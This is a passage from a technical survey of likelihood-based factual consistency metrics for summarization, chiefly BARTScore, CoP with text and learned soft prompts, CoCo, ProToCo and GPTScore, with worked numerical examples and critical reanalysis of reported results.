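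These results are compatible because the two summaries in a pair share an article and nearly all their words, so topic and style affect both scores about equally. Suppose one article's correct and edited summaries score −0.8 and −1.0, and another's score −1.6 and −1.9. Both pairs are in the right order, but the first article's false summary scores higher than the second article's true one, so no single cut-off separates true from false. BARTScore is therefore much better suited to choosing between similar summaries of one article than to deciding whether a single summary is consistent. Its success on pairs may also partly reflect fluency, since a word swapped into a finished sentence may be less predictable as well as unsupported by the article.

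BARTScore's high correlation on QAGS-CNN (0.735) may have a similar explanation, because copied text is common in those summaries and is both likely and usually supported. ROUGE-2, which just counts shared word pairs, has a correlation of 0.459 on this set but only 0.097 on QAGS-XSum, where BARTScore is also weak. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) found that two trained consistency metrics, FactCC and DAE, correlated more strongly with the average length of copied passages (0.59 and 0.76) than with human scores (0.36 and 0.38). They did not test BARTScore, so its dependence on copying is a plausible guess.

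A likelihood score also favours text from models similar to the scorer. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained two sizes of BART and two of T5 to summarize news, then used each as both writer and scorer. Every model gave its own summaries the best average score. T5-base, for example, gave its own summaries an average of −0.226 and the other models' summaries between −0.331 and −0.344. This bias may be another reason for the weak correlation on QAGS-XSum, where the summaries came from a BART model. Their errors are words to which one BART model assigned high probability, and another BART model may well do the same.

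He et al. also found that repetition can raise BARTScore. This matters for consistency because the score is an average, so repeating a true statement could raise the score of a summary that also contains a false one. They also found that BARTScore can give high scores to copied source text and to summaries cut short, but these weaknesses matter less here because neither copying nor truncation adds unsupported content.

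### Where likelihood scoring stands now

*TRUE* (2022) compared metrics on 11 datasets and recommended starting with methods based on question answering or entailment (classifying whether one text follows from another).

BARTScore is still used as a baseline, as in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on 900 answers from three language models, using short reference answers as the source. Even with cut-offs chosen to fit the human labels, its agreement with them averaged a kappa of 0.335, against 0.739 for GPT-5-mini with a written prompt. The best cut-off was −3.18 for answers from Llama-3-8B but −4.46 for those from Gemma-2-9B, so a cut-off that suits one model's answers can fail for another's. However, the task puts BARTScore at a disadvantage because the labels accept true details that the reference does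 not contain. When GPT-5-mini was prompted instead to judge whether the reference supported each answer, its kappa fell to 0.409.

Giving written instructions to a larger model does not fully remove the preference for expected wording. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that prompted models also favour text with low perplexity when scoring SummEval summaries. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the negative of the average log probability, so it is low when the wording is expected. The effect may be moderate. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge model chose between answers written in the same or different languages, and the correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Perplexity would then account for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in its preferences.

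## CoP with text prompts: scoring the summary twice

CoP, short for "controlling the preference", is another score built from a frozen model's probabilities, but it adds the summary itself to the input. She et al. score each summary twice, once with the article alone as input and once with the summary placed in front of the article. Adding the summary should only slightly raise the probability of a word the article already supports, but it should make an unsupported word much more probable, because the model can get that word only from the added summary.

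### The two passes

The main version uses BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and works as follows.

1. A program puts the article in the encoder and reads off the log probability of each summary token by forced decoding. Call this $P_1$. Its average over the summary is BARTScore.
2. The program puts the summary and then the article in the encoder, and reads off the log probabilities of the same tokens again. Call this $P_2$.
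3. It takes $P_2 - P_1$ for each token. A large rise marks a token that the article did not support.
4. To score the whole summary, it averages the differences and reverses the sign, so that higher scores mean better consistency:

$$\text{CoP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X) - \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, [Y; X])\right]$$

Here $X$ is the article, $Y$ is the summary and $[Y; X]$ is the summary followed by the article. The table applies this to the false summary "Charney was cleared last year". All the probabilities are invented, and the article-only ones are the same as in the BARTScore example.

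| Word | Article only | Summary added | Rise in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| was | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| cleared | 0.02 | 0.8 | 3.69 |
| last | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.50 |
| year | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The average rise is 1.25, and most of it comes from "cleared". If the words of the supported summary, "Charney was ousted last year", reach similar probabilities in the second pass (0.9 for the first four and 0.95 for "year"), its average rise is only 0.59.

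The logarithm matters a good deal here. In plain probabilities, "cleared" rises by 0.78 and "was" by 0.30, a ratio of less than three to one. In log probabilities the ratio is about nine to one. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, point out that the CoP paper presents the difference in plain probabilities, while its implementation takes logarithms without explaining why. They built a metric of their own, FFLM, in which a CoP-style difference carries half the weight. Without logarithms, its correlation with human scores fell from 28.3 to 11.5 on QAGS-XSum and from 62.2 to 57.5 on FRANK-CNN. (Correlations in this section are Pearson, multiplied by 100, unless marked otherwise.)

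### CoCo: hiding the evidence instead

A year before CoP, Xie and colleagues tried the opposite change to the input. Their metric, CoCo, hides the parts of the article that relate to the summary and measures how far the probabilities of the summary's words fall. The probability should fall a lot for a supported word, because the model was relying on the article to predict it, and hardly at all for a word the model would have predicted anyway.

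In one example, the article reports that Tiger Woods practised at Augusta on Monday, and the summary begins "The American". CoCo gives "Augusta" 0.41 and "Monday" 0.63, but "American" only 0.03. Woods is American, but the article doesn't say so, so the low score is right by the usual convention. CoCo uses plain probabilities and counts only key words such as nouns and verbs.

Deciding how much to hide is difficult. If the mask covers only the matching word, the model can often infer it from the rest of the sentence. If the mask covers too much, Xie and colleagues warn, every word may score near zero. They tested masks of one token, five tokens, a sentence and the whole article. Hiding sentences worked best on both QAGS sets, and hiding five tokens worked best on SummEval. CoP avoids this choice because it always adds the whole summary and removes nothing. It also needs little hardware; according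 to She and colleagues' code page, their experiments used a single consumer graphics card and about 10 GB of its memory.

Whether CoP or CoCo does better seems to depend on the data. When Jia and colleagues ran both metrics on the same BART model, CoP had a correlation of 73.0 on QAGS-CNN, against 71.7 for CoCo with sentence masks. CoP's lead was much larger against the 58.84 that Xie and colleagues had published for CoCo. On the same BART model, CoP was also ahead on QAGS-XSum (26.6 to 16.5) and FRANK-XSum (22.8 to 16.3), while CoCo was ahead on FRANK-CNN (60.9 to 56.1) and SummEval (39.4 to 23.6).

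### How much the second pass adds to BARTScore

BARTScore is the more informative comparison because it is CoP without the second pass. CoP had the higher correlation on all four datasets in the original paper, but the size of the gain depends heavily on whose BARTScore figures are used. The table also includes Yuan and colleagues' published results for BARTScore without added phrases, and results from Jia and colleagues' 2023 re-run.

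| Set | BARTScore, original paper | BARTScore, CoP paper | CoP, CoP paper | BARTScore, re-run | CoP, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN | 73.5 | 71.43 | 73.02 | 67.3 | 73.0 |
| QAGS-XSum | 18.4 | 22.65 | 26.63 | 8.0 | 26.6 |
| FRANK-CNN | – | 55.84 | 56.09 | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| FRANK-XSum | – | 17.43 | 22.77 | 17.4 | 22.8 |

The CoP figures reproduce almost exactly, but the QAGS baselines do not. On QAGS-CNN, CoP is 5.7 points ahead of the re-run BARTScore and 1.6 ahead of the BARTScore result in the CoP paper, but half a point behind the result in the original BARTScore paper. The QAGS sets are also small, and with 239 summaries a correlation of about 25 has a standard error of roughly 6 points. The difference between CoP and BARTScore probably has a smaller error, because both share the first pass, but a gain of 1.6 points is still too small to rely on.

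The clearest gains are on XSum, where CoP beats every version of the baseline, but they start from a low base. A correlation of 26.63 means the score accounts for about 7% of the variation in human ratings. On FRANK-CNN, CoP gains almost nothing, and in the re-run its Spearman correlation was lower than BARTScore's (51.0 against 53.0).

The second pass helps even less for yes-or-no judgments. Jia and colleagues also tested both metrics on the six SummaC datasets, choosing cut-offs on the validation sets. CoP's balanced accuracy was higher on four of them, including XSumFaith (61.5% against 56.9%), but lower on SummEval (63.9% against 66.7%) and FRANK (77.7% against 80.2%). The average over the six rose only from 65.3% to 66.2%.

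### What if the model copied perfectly?

The second pass was meant to cancel the model's preference for expected wording, which BARTScore mixes with support from the source. The argument is that this preference affects $P_1$ and $P_2$ alike, so subtracting one from the other should remove it. The formula limits this argument. The following analysis of that limit is not a finding of the CoP paper.

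If the model copied the added summary perfectly, every token would have a probability of 1 in the second pass, so $P_2$ would be zero everywhere and $P_2 - P_1$ would be $-P_1$. CoP would then equal BARTScore and rank summaries identically. The Charney example is close to this. BARTScore separates the true summary from the false one by 0.68, and CoP by 0.66.

BARTScore gives the clumsy but supported summary "Previous year saw Charney ousted" −2.32, well below the −1.37 it gives the false "Charney was cleared last year". For CoP to reverse that order, the clumsy summary's average rise must be less than 1.25, so its average $P_2$ must stay below about −1.08. The typical token probability would then be below about 0.34, even though the exact sentence is now in the input. The model must therefore be much worse at copying clumsy wording than smooth wording. That is possible, but BART fine-tuned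 on CNN/DailyMail has learned to copy heavily from its input.

The tiny gain on FRANK-CNN is consistent with near-perfect copying. However, the lower Spearman correlation in the re-run means that the second pass changed the order of some summaries, and the changes did not bring their order closer to the human one. On XSum the second pass must contribute something useful, since a constant $P_2$ could not have raised the correlation.

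The second pass helped most when She and colleagues replaced BART with T5, where it raised the correlation from 43.82 to 69.29. So the two-pass method works with more than one model, and it can improve results even when a model's likelihood alone is a poor guide. The two models' final correlations are also much closer together than their correlations from likelihood alone.

Using LLaMA-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, Jia and colleagues measured how much more probable a summary becomes with the article than without it. This subtracts the model's bias toward expected wording more directly than CoP does. They compared this measure with a version of CoP's difference, using the same token weights for both.

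| Set | Compared with no article | Compared with summary added |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN | 11.9 | 74.3 |
| FRANK-CNN | 32.0 | 59.9 |
| SummEval | 24.9 | 54.8 |
| QAGS-XSum | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| FRANK-XSum | 20.0 | 24.7 |

The direct subtraction did very badly on CNN/DailyMail, where it should have done well if CoP's success came mainly from removing the preference for expected wording. This makes it more likely that much of CoP's correlation there comes from the first pass, though the direct subtraction may also fail for reasons of its own. For example, a rare name whose probability rises from 0.0001 without the article to 0.5 with it gains 8.5 in log probability, so a summary could score well just by naming many people. SummEval would allow a better test because it has separate human ratings of fluency. If the second pass works as intended, CoP should correlate less with those ratings than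 BARTScore does.

### Finding the unsupported words

CoP produces a rise for every token, so it can also mark which words are wrong. She and colleagues report that it reaches an F1 of 63.54 on this task without training, compared with 63.61 for DHC, the best earlier method. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported) with recall (the share of unsupported tokens that are flagged).

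DHC comes from *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020), which fine-tuned a language model on artificially corrupted summaries and tested it on the XSumFaith annotations. The model alone averages about 61.7 over the outputs of four summarization systems. Also flagging every word that has no synonym in the article raises the average to 63.61. CoP looks impressive for matching this combination of a trained detector and a dictionary without any training.

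But it is easy to get a fairly high F1 on this data, because between 38% and 53% of the tokens in the four systems' summaries are unsupported. A method that flagged every token would average an F1 of about 62.6. The trained DHC model on its own scores lower than that, although it is more selective, with an average precision of 57% and a recall of 68%. The combined version of DHC finds 89% of the unsupported tokens, but only half of the tokens it flags are unsupported. CoP may balance precision and recall better, but an F1 of 63.54 is not enough to establish that it can locate errors.

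### Prompts for particular kinds of error

The difference between the passes depends on what the added text supplies, so She and colleagues also tried to make CoP sensitive to particular kinds of error by changing that text. They appended entities to the prompt for entity errors and resolved the pronouns for coreference errors. In the earlier example "They had founded the company", the prompt would spell out that "they" means the employees. This may help because "they" is common enough to be probable in both passes, even when it refers to the wrong people.

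They also changed the averaging so that tokens relevant to the category, such as names for entity errors, counted double. Together, the two changes raised the correlation with human labels for each category by roughly one to three points.

It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the prompt, because She and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. Reweighting alone could produce a gain. For example, two ten-word summaries might each contain two names. In the first, the names are unsupported and rise by 3 each, while the other eight words rise by 0.4 each. In the second, two verbs rise by 3 each, while the other eight words, including the names, rise by 0.4 each. Both summaries have an average rise of 0.92. If the names count double, the averages become 1.27 and 0.83, so the summary with the entity error now scores higher without any change to the prompt.

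Running the new prompt with equal weights and the original prompt with doubled weights would separate the two effects. Without these runs, the experiment is only weak evidence that a text prompt can direct a frozen model towards one type of error. The human labels add uncertainty, since FRANK's annotators agreed only moderately on each error's category.

### Reading probabilities or asking a question

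CoP's text prompt is unusual because it contains no instruction and the model never generates an answer. Jia and colleagues compared this approach with asking LLaMA-7B to rate a summary's consistency. They tried several wordings from earlier studies and kept the best result for each dataset.

| Set | Written question | CoP |
|---|---|---|
| FRANK-CNN | −1.3 | 59.7 |
| QAGS-CNN | 2.4 | 74.3 |
| SummEval | 9.5 | 55.1 |
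| FRANK-XSum | 3.0 | 24.6 |
| QAGS-XSum | −6.9 | 19.0 |

The same frozen model seems fairly good at judging consistency when a program reads its probabilities, but useless when asked for a rating. This is partly because this version of LLaMA was not trained to follow instructions, and Jia and colleagues gave a summary the lowest rating whenever they could not find a valid answer in the output. Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA trained on instructions, did better, but its Spearman correlation was still only 19.8 on its best dataset.

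Changing the model also affected CoP more than adding the second pass had. On SummEval, replacing BART with LLaMA-7B raised CoP's correlation from 23.6 to 55.1 and its balanced accuracy from 63.9% to 83.6%. Jia and colleagues suggest that BART's training on news summaries biased it towards systems that write in their own words, even though systems that copy whole sentences are usually more consistent. On QAGS-XSum, however, the correlation fell from 26.6 to 19.0.

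Later detectors also measure how a model uses its source. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) looks for unsupported content in answers based on retrieved documents. It combines a measure of how strongly the documents affect the model's predictions with a measure of how those predictions change from layer to layer. Its ROC AUC was up to 13% higher than that of earlier methods of this kind.

Asking a model whether a source supports an answer can still work less well than examining the model's internal activations. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a language model read the source, the question and the answer, then trained a simple classifier on its activations. In all four models they tested, the classifier's ROC AUC was at least 0.166 higher than that of asking the same model directly. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but the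 result suggests that a model's activations can contain information about support that a plain question does not reveal.

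## CoP with a learned prompt: training 0.02% of the parameters

CoP can also learn from labelled examples. She et al. placed a soft prompt around the added summary. They kept BART frozen and trained the prompt on summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. With 1,200 training summaries, CoP's F1 at finding unsupported words rose from 63.72 to 69.61. The gain is sizeable, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and it did not include full fine-tuning of the same model.

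### Where the vectors go

The soft prompt has two parts, called A and B here, and both passes include them.

| Pass | Input to the encoder |
|---|---|
| First | A, B, article |
| Second | A, summary, B, article |

As in the untrained version, the program uses forced decoding to get the summary's log probabilities in each pass. The vectors are in both passes, so the summary is still the only difference between the two inputs. If the vectors were only in the second pass, $P_2 - P_1$ would mix their effect with the summary's.

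The vectors can still change the difference, since A and B surround the summary in one pass and are adjacent in the other. Training could therefore make BART copy supported words less readily than unsupported ones, so that near-perfect copying no longer reduces CoP to BARTScore.

The soft prompt has a reported size of 0.08 million parameters, or 0.02% of BART's roughly 406 million weights. BART's vectors have width 1,024, so 40 vectors in each part make 2 × 40 × 1,024 = 81,920 numbers, which matches the reported size. She and colleagues write that "the same prompt vector" goes before and after the summary, but if A and B shared their numbers, the total would be only 40,960, or 0.04 million. More likely, the two parts have the same form but separate values. She and colleagues also used a shorter prompt with five vectors in each part, reported as 0.01 million parameters. That figure doesn't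 settle the question, because separate values would make 10,240 numbers and shared values 5,120, and both round to 0.01 million.

### A loss with no floor

The loss uses a label $c_i$ for each token, +1 if the token is consistent with the article and −1 if it is not:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i c_i\,(P_{2,i} - P_{1,i})$$

Lowering this sum shrinks the difference for supported tokens and enlarges it for unsupported ones, which separates the two groups. In the invented example "Charney was cleared last year", the differences were 0.59, 0.41, 3.69, 1.50 and 0.05. Only "cleared" is unsupported, so the loss is 0.59 + 0.41 − 3.69 + 1.50 + 0.05 = −1.14. If training lowers the difference for "last" to 0.40 and raises it for "cleared" to 4.50, the loss falls to −3.05. A cut-off of 1 would wrongly flag "last" before training but not after.

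The usual loss for prompt tuning, −log of the correct answer's probability, cannot go below zero. Once the model gives the right answer with near certainty, that example has almost no further influence. CoP's loss has no such floor if the differences are in log probabilities. For example, cutting the article-only probability of "cleared" from 0.02 to 0.0002 would lower the loss by another 4.61, although the word was already easy to flag. Bringing the difference for "last" down from 1.50 to zero would lower the loss by only 1.50. With plain probabilities, the loss could not fall below −1 per token. The CoP paper defines the difference in plain probabilities, but its scoring code takes logarithms, so the training code may too.

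The loss can also fall without separating supported from unsupported tokens any better. About 46% of the tokens in this data are unsupported. If training lowered every difference by 1, the supported tokens would lower the average loss by 0.54 and the unsupported ones would raise it by 0.46. That is a net drop of 0.08, but the gap between the two groups would stay the same.

A falling training loss is therefore weak evidence that the soft prompt is getting better at finding errors, and long training could fit a few extreme tokens better while fitting the rest worse. Keeping the prompt small and stopping training when F1 on held-out data stops improving help protect against this. One could also change the loss to exclude tokens already well past the cut-off, but that would add another setting to choose.

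The prompt-length experiments suggest that overfitting was a problem. F1 improved as She and colleagues lengthened the prompt, but fell past a certain length. Longer prompts have more parameters that can fit quirks of the training set, though they can also be harder to train.

### The results

She and her colleagues used 1,200 summaries for training, 400 for validation and 400 for testing. The total matches XSumFaith's 500 summaries from each of four summarization systems. In a second setting, they trained on only 300. They needed only one graphics card, and used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001, 20 times the rate that did so badly for soft prompts in PEFT-Bench.

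The table compares the results with DAE, a trained detector from Goyal and Durrett. DAE predicts whether the article supports each grammatical link between two words of the summary, such as the one between "Charney" and "cleared".

| Method | Training summaries | Trained parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoP, untrained | 0 | 0 | 63.72 |
| CoP, soft prompt | 300 | 0.01 million | 66.56 |
| CoP, soft prompt | 1,200 | 0.08 million | 69.61 |
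| DAE | 2,000 | 109 million | 65.00 |

Without training, CoP scores barely above the roughly 62.6 that flagging every token would get. Training on 1,200 summaries puts it about seven points above that baseline, which is much better evidence that it can locate errors. The first 300 summaries added 2.8 points, and increasing the number to 1,200 added another 3.1. However, the 300-summary run used the shorter prompt, so the second gain may come partly from the extra vectors.

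These labels take a fair amount of work to collect. With three annotators per summary, 1,200 training items required 3,600 careful readings of an article and its summary. But each summary provides a label for every token, which is much more information for training the soft prompt than a single yes or no.

### DAE and DHC had different training and test data

CoP's 4.6-point lead over DAE is less certain than it looks in the table, because DAE's score of 65.00 comes from Goyal and Durrett's own paper. They trained on 2,000 summaries and tested on another 500, which together make up all of XSumFaith, so their data probably included the human-written summaries as well as those from the four systems. F1 depends on how many tokens are unsupported. Flagging every token scores about 55 on the system with the fewest unsupported tokens and 69 on the one with the most. A different mix of summaries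 could therefore raise or lower DAE's score even if the detector stayed the same.

Deciding when to stop training also matters. Goyal and Durrett report an F1 of 71.3 for the DAE checkpoint that did best on the test data. This isn't a fair result, since nobody can choose a checkpoint that way in practice, but it is 6.3 points higher than the ordinary DAE result. The choice of checkpoint therefore changed DAE's score by more than the gap between DAE and CoP. CoP had 400 validation summaries to help choose a checkpoint, whereas a split into 2,000 and 500 leaves none for validation.

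An F1 score from 400 one-sentence summaries is also imprecise. Assuming F1 has a standard deviation of 30 points across summaries, the standard error is 30/√400, or 1.5 points. The version trained on 300 summaries scores 1.56 points higher than DAE, a lead of about one standard error, and DAE's different test set adds further uncertainty.

DHC, the other trained comparison, used no human labels in training. To make its training data, *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* removed words from a correct summary and had BART fill the gaps without seeing the article. A program then compared the new version with the original and labelled the changed words as unsupported. RoBERTa, the language model trained on these examples, accepts at most 512 tokens, so it missed an average of 158 tokens of each article. DHC's average of 63.61 covers all 500 summaries from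 each system, while CoP's covers 400 test items.

Even the CoP rows may not all use the same test items. The untrained score here, 63.72, differs slightly from the 63.54 in the comparison with DHC. One figure may pool all the tokens while the other averages over the four systems, or the summaries may differ. The split also needs checking. If it separated summaries of the same article, the soft prompt could have been trained on one system's summary and tested on another's.

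### Would full fine-tuning have done better?

CoP and DAE differ in model, loss and data as well as in the number of trained parameters. To measure how much freezing BART hurts performance, one would have to fully fine-tune the same BART on the same 1,200 summaries. It would be fairer to add a small classifier that labels each token and train everything with the usual loss than to keep CoP's loss, which has no lower bound and is therefore riskier with 406 million trainable weights. A LoRA version would also be useful.

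Results on other tasks suggest that a soft prompt would do worse than full fine-tuning. BART is smaller than the models on which Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning. *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared methods that train few parameters with full fine-tuning on an even smaller model, RoBERTa-base. It used prefix-tuning because ordinary prompt tuning did poorly on models of this size. It averaged results over 10 to 20 runs with different random seeds and used separate data to decide when to stop training.

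| Training examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 (3 tasks) | 62.7 | 70.6 | 53.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 (5 tasks) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 74.8 |
| Over 10,000 (4 tasks) | 91.3 | 90.6 | 90.4 |

LoRA did best on the smallest datasets, while prefix-tuning did worse than full fine-tuning at every dataset size. On the entailment task RTE, prefix-tuning averaged 57.4%, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. But CoP has an advantage over these classifiers because it produces a score before any training, so the soft prompt only has to improve that score.

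Chen and colleagues also show that a single good run can hide a large average gap between prefix-tuning and full fine-tuning. Prefix-tuning's RTE scores had a standard deviation of 8 points between seeds, yet on most of the 12 tasks its best run came close to the best run of full fine-tuning. In a separate test, using the same data to decide when to stop training and to report results raised prefix-tuning's RTE accuracy from 57.8% to 67.2%. CoP avoids that error by using a separate validation set, but its results do not include repeated seeds, so we don't know how much its score of 69.61 would vary between them.

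The paper also doesn't test the trained prompt on another dataset. A detector trained on one corpus can fail on another. When Goyal and Durrett moved DAE from XSum to CNN/DailyMail, its accuracy fell to 55.9%. Soft prompts may transfer better, but the evidence from question answering was mixed.

### Little later work on the same task

There has been very little work since 2022 on training soft prompts to judge factual consistency. Jia and colleagues reproduced the untrained version of CoP but not the trained one, although She and colleagues' code page points to a folder for prompt tuning.

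The most similar later test had discouraging results. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to decide whether evidence supports a claim containing numbers. They created false claims by editing the numbers in true ones. In one example, the unemployment rate is 3.5% in the evidence and "six percent" in the edited claim. They trained either 20 soft prompt vectors or QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights. In both cases they also trained a small output layer for the verdict.

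| Method | Accuracy on original true claims | Accuracy on claims edited to be false | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, text prompt only | 86.4 | 62.8 | 74.6 |
| Soft prompt | 81.7 | 35.8 | 58.8 |
| QLoRA | 93.2 | 97.7 | 95.4 |

The soft prompt did worse than the untrained model. It accepted nearly two thirds of the false claims, so overall it was not much better than guessing. The comparison slightly favors the untrained model, because Aarnes and Setty left out answers they could not parse, but this cannot explain QLoRA's lead. The soft prompt's size alone cannot explain its failure either. Its 20 vectors, at Qwen3-8B's width of 4,096, contain 81,920 numbers, the same as CoP's longer prompt.

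Poor training settings may explain more. Aarnes and Setty kept QLoRA's settings for the soft prompt, including a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of CoP's. The results also come from single runs. The study therefore does not rule out soft prompts for checking claims, but it suggests that they need settings tuned for them, while LoRA worked with ordinary ones.

Other recent studies train soft prompts for related tasks. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) uses them to reduce hallucinations in a frozen model's answers, with a separate judge model to choose the best prompt. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* uses them to train the judge itself, but to rate bias, toxicity and personalization. *CORRECT* (2025), a fact-checking method, computes its prompt vectors from the evidence, so each claim gets different ones. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks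 Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025), which judges claims without a source document, sorts existing detectors into text prompts, classifiers trained on a model's activations, and fine-tuning with LoRA, with no category for prompt tuning.

One likely reason for the lack of interest is that large models made it easy to label data automatically. *TrueTeacher* (2023) used the large model FLAN-PaLM to label summaries as consistent or not, then fine-tuned a smaller T5 model on those labels. With enough automatic labels, there is less need for a method that can learn from a few hundred human ones.

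### ProToCo: training on rewordings of a claim

Another way to train with few labels is to derive more labels from them. *Prompt to be Consistent is Better than Self-Consistent?* (Zeng and Gao, 2023) did this for claim verification with a method called ProToCo. The model receives evidence and a claim in a text prompt of the form "Suppose [evidence]. Can we infer [claim]?" It answers "yes" if the evidence supports the claim, "no" if the evidence refutes it, and "maybe" if there is not enough information. Under the definition of factual consistency used for summaries, both "no" and "maybe" would count as inconsistent.

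ProToCo then creates variants of the claim by putting "it is true that", "it is unclear that" or "it is false that" in front of it. The answer to the original claim determines the right answer to each variant.

| Original claim | It is true that... | It is unclear that... | It is false that... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
| No | No | No | Yes |

For example, if the evidence supports "Charney was ousted", the model should output "no" for "It is false that Charney was ousted". One human label thus gives four training examples. The variants share nearly all their words, so a model that only matches words between the evidence and the claim will get some of them wrong.

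Zeng and Gao used T0, a T5-based model with 3 billion parameters that had already learned to follow prompts for many tasks. They kept its original weights frozen and used a method called (IA)³ to train a set of vectors inside its layers. These vectors multiply the attention keys and values and some other activations, so a value of 1.2 strengthens one feature by 20% and a value of 0 switches it off. Unlike a soft prompt, the vectors don't make the input longer.

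The few-shot experiments trained on 12 labelled claims, four for each of the three answers. A second version had no labelled claims, so it used the model's own answer to each original claim as the label for that claim's variants. Zeng and Gao call this zero-shot, although it involves training on 90 claims, and choosing 30 from each class requires knowing the labels. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for each answer, over four random seeds. Always giving the same answer scores about 0.2.

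| Set | 12 labels, no variants | 12 labels, ProToCo | No training | No labels, ProToCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFACT (scientific claims) | 0.382 | 0.498 | 0.305 | 0.331 |
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 0.851 | 0.891 | 0.433 | 0.479 |
| VitaminC (Wikipedia revisions) | 0.489 | 0.520 | 0.400 | 0.386 |

The variants helped most on SciFACT, where the gain of 0.116 is well above the standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.03. The gain on VitaminC is only 0.031, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.05, so it could be due to chance. The advantage shrank on both Wikipedia datasets as the number of labels increased.

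On FEVER, ProToCo with 12 labels beat a model trained on the full dataset. However, FEVER has no evidence for claims in the "not enough information" class, so Zeng and Gao paired each of them with a random sentence from Wikipedia. A model can often recognize such a pair just because the sentence is about a different topic. This probably makes FEVER much easier than judging summaries, where unsupported details are usually on the same topic as the article.

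VitaminC is closer to the summary task. It pairs a claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence, one that supports it and one that contradicts it, so a single changed detail decides the answer. On VitaminC, ProToCo did much worse than the fully trained model, and without labels it did slightly worse than with no training. A model's answers can be compatible with each other and still be wrong. For example, a model that wrongly accepts "Charney was cleared" can satisfy every rule by also rejecting "It is false that Charney was cleared". When the model learns from its own answers, training reinforces the mistake.

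Training on a few labels still worked better than putting them in a much larger model's text prompt. With one example per class, ProToCo scored 0.774 on FEVER and 0.439 on VitaminC. OPT-30B, a model ten times larger, scored 0.442 and 0.284 with the same number of examples in its prompt. But OPT-30B was not trained to follow instructions, and Zeng and Gao lacked the computing resources to test whether the largest models of the time gave compatible answers without any training.

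## GPTScore and G-Eval: written instructions for larger models

GPTScore and G-Eval, both from 2023, gave written instructions to larger models, including some that had been trained to follow instructions. GPTScore puts an instruction in front of the text and computes a likelihood score, as BARTScore does. G-Eval has the model state a rating instead. The models are now several generations old, so the differences between prompts are more informative than the scores themselves.

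### GPTScore: likelihood after an instruction

Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, reasoned that if a prompt asks for a factually consistent summary, the model should give consistent summaries a higher probability. The score is

$$\text{GPTScore}(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, T(d, a, S); \theta)$$

This is BARTScore's formula with $h$ for the summary and a template $T$ in place of the plain article. The template combines a task description $d$, the quality $a$ to be judged, and the source $S$. For consistency on SummEval, it reads "Generate factually consistent summary for the following text:", followed by the article, "Tl;dr" and the summary. Changing a few words adapts the template to another quality.

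With the Charney article, the instruction should make "cleared" less probable, but GPTScore still shares BARTScore's preference for expected wording.

Fu and colleagues tested 19 models with 80 million to 175 billion parameters. They compared prompts with no instruction, with an instruction, and with an instruction plus a few worked examples. They did not try worked examples on summaries, so the closest test is translation accuracy, which also covers unfactual content but compares each translation with a human reference. The table gives average correlations with human scores, Pearson for QAGS-XSum and Spearman for translation.

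| Models | QAGS-XSum, no instruction | QAGS-XSum, instruction | Translation, no instruction | Translation, instruction | Translation, instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.159 | 0.180 | 0.272 | 0.271 | 0.297 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-J | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.258 | 0.270 | 0.303 |
| OPT | 0.206 | 0.196 | 0.287 | 0.294 | 0.303 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.277 | 0.278 | 0.283 |
| Average | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.274 | 0.278 | 0.297 |

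On QAGS-XSum, the instruction raised the correlation for all five FLAN-T5 models, which are T5 models trained on many written instructions. It lowered the correlation for all five OPT models, which had no such training. In the GPT-3 family, the correlation rose by 0.057 and 0.069 for two mid-sized versions and changed by no more than 0.013 for the two largest.

The SummEval results count against training on instructions as a possible explanation for this pattern. The average correlation for consistency on SummEval rose only from 0.404 to 0.414, and OPT-6.7B had one of the larger gains, from 0.421 to 0.457. QAGS-XSum is also small, so many of these differences could be noise.

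It is also unclear whether the instruction needs to mention consistency. One could test this by scoring the same summaries with the instruction for coherence. If the correlation with consistency labels rose just as much, the gain would come from having any instruction.

On translation, worked examples helped more than the instruction did, though the effect depended on the model. For the smallest GPT-3 version, two examples lowered the correlation from 0.237 to 0.215, while twelve raised it to 0.295. For text-davinci-003, a large version trained with human feedback, twelve examples barely changed the correlation, from 0.295 to 0.298.

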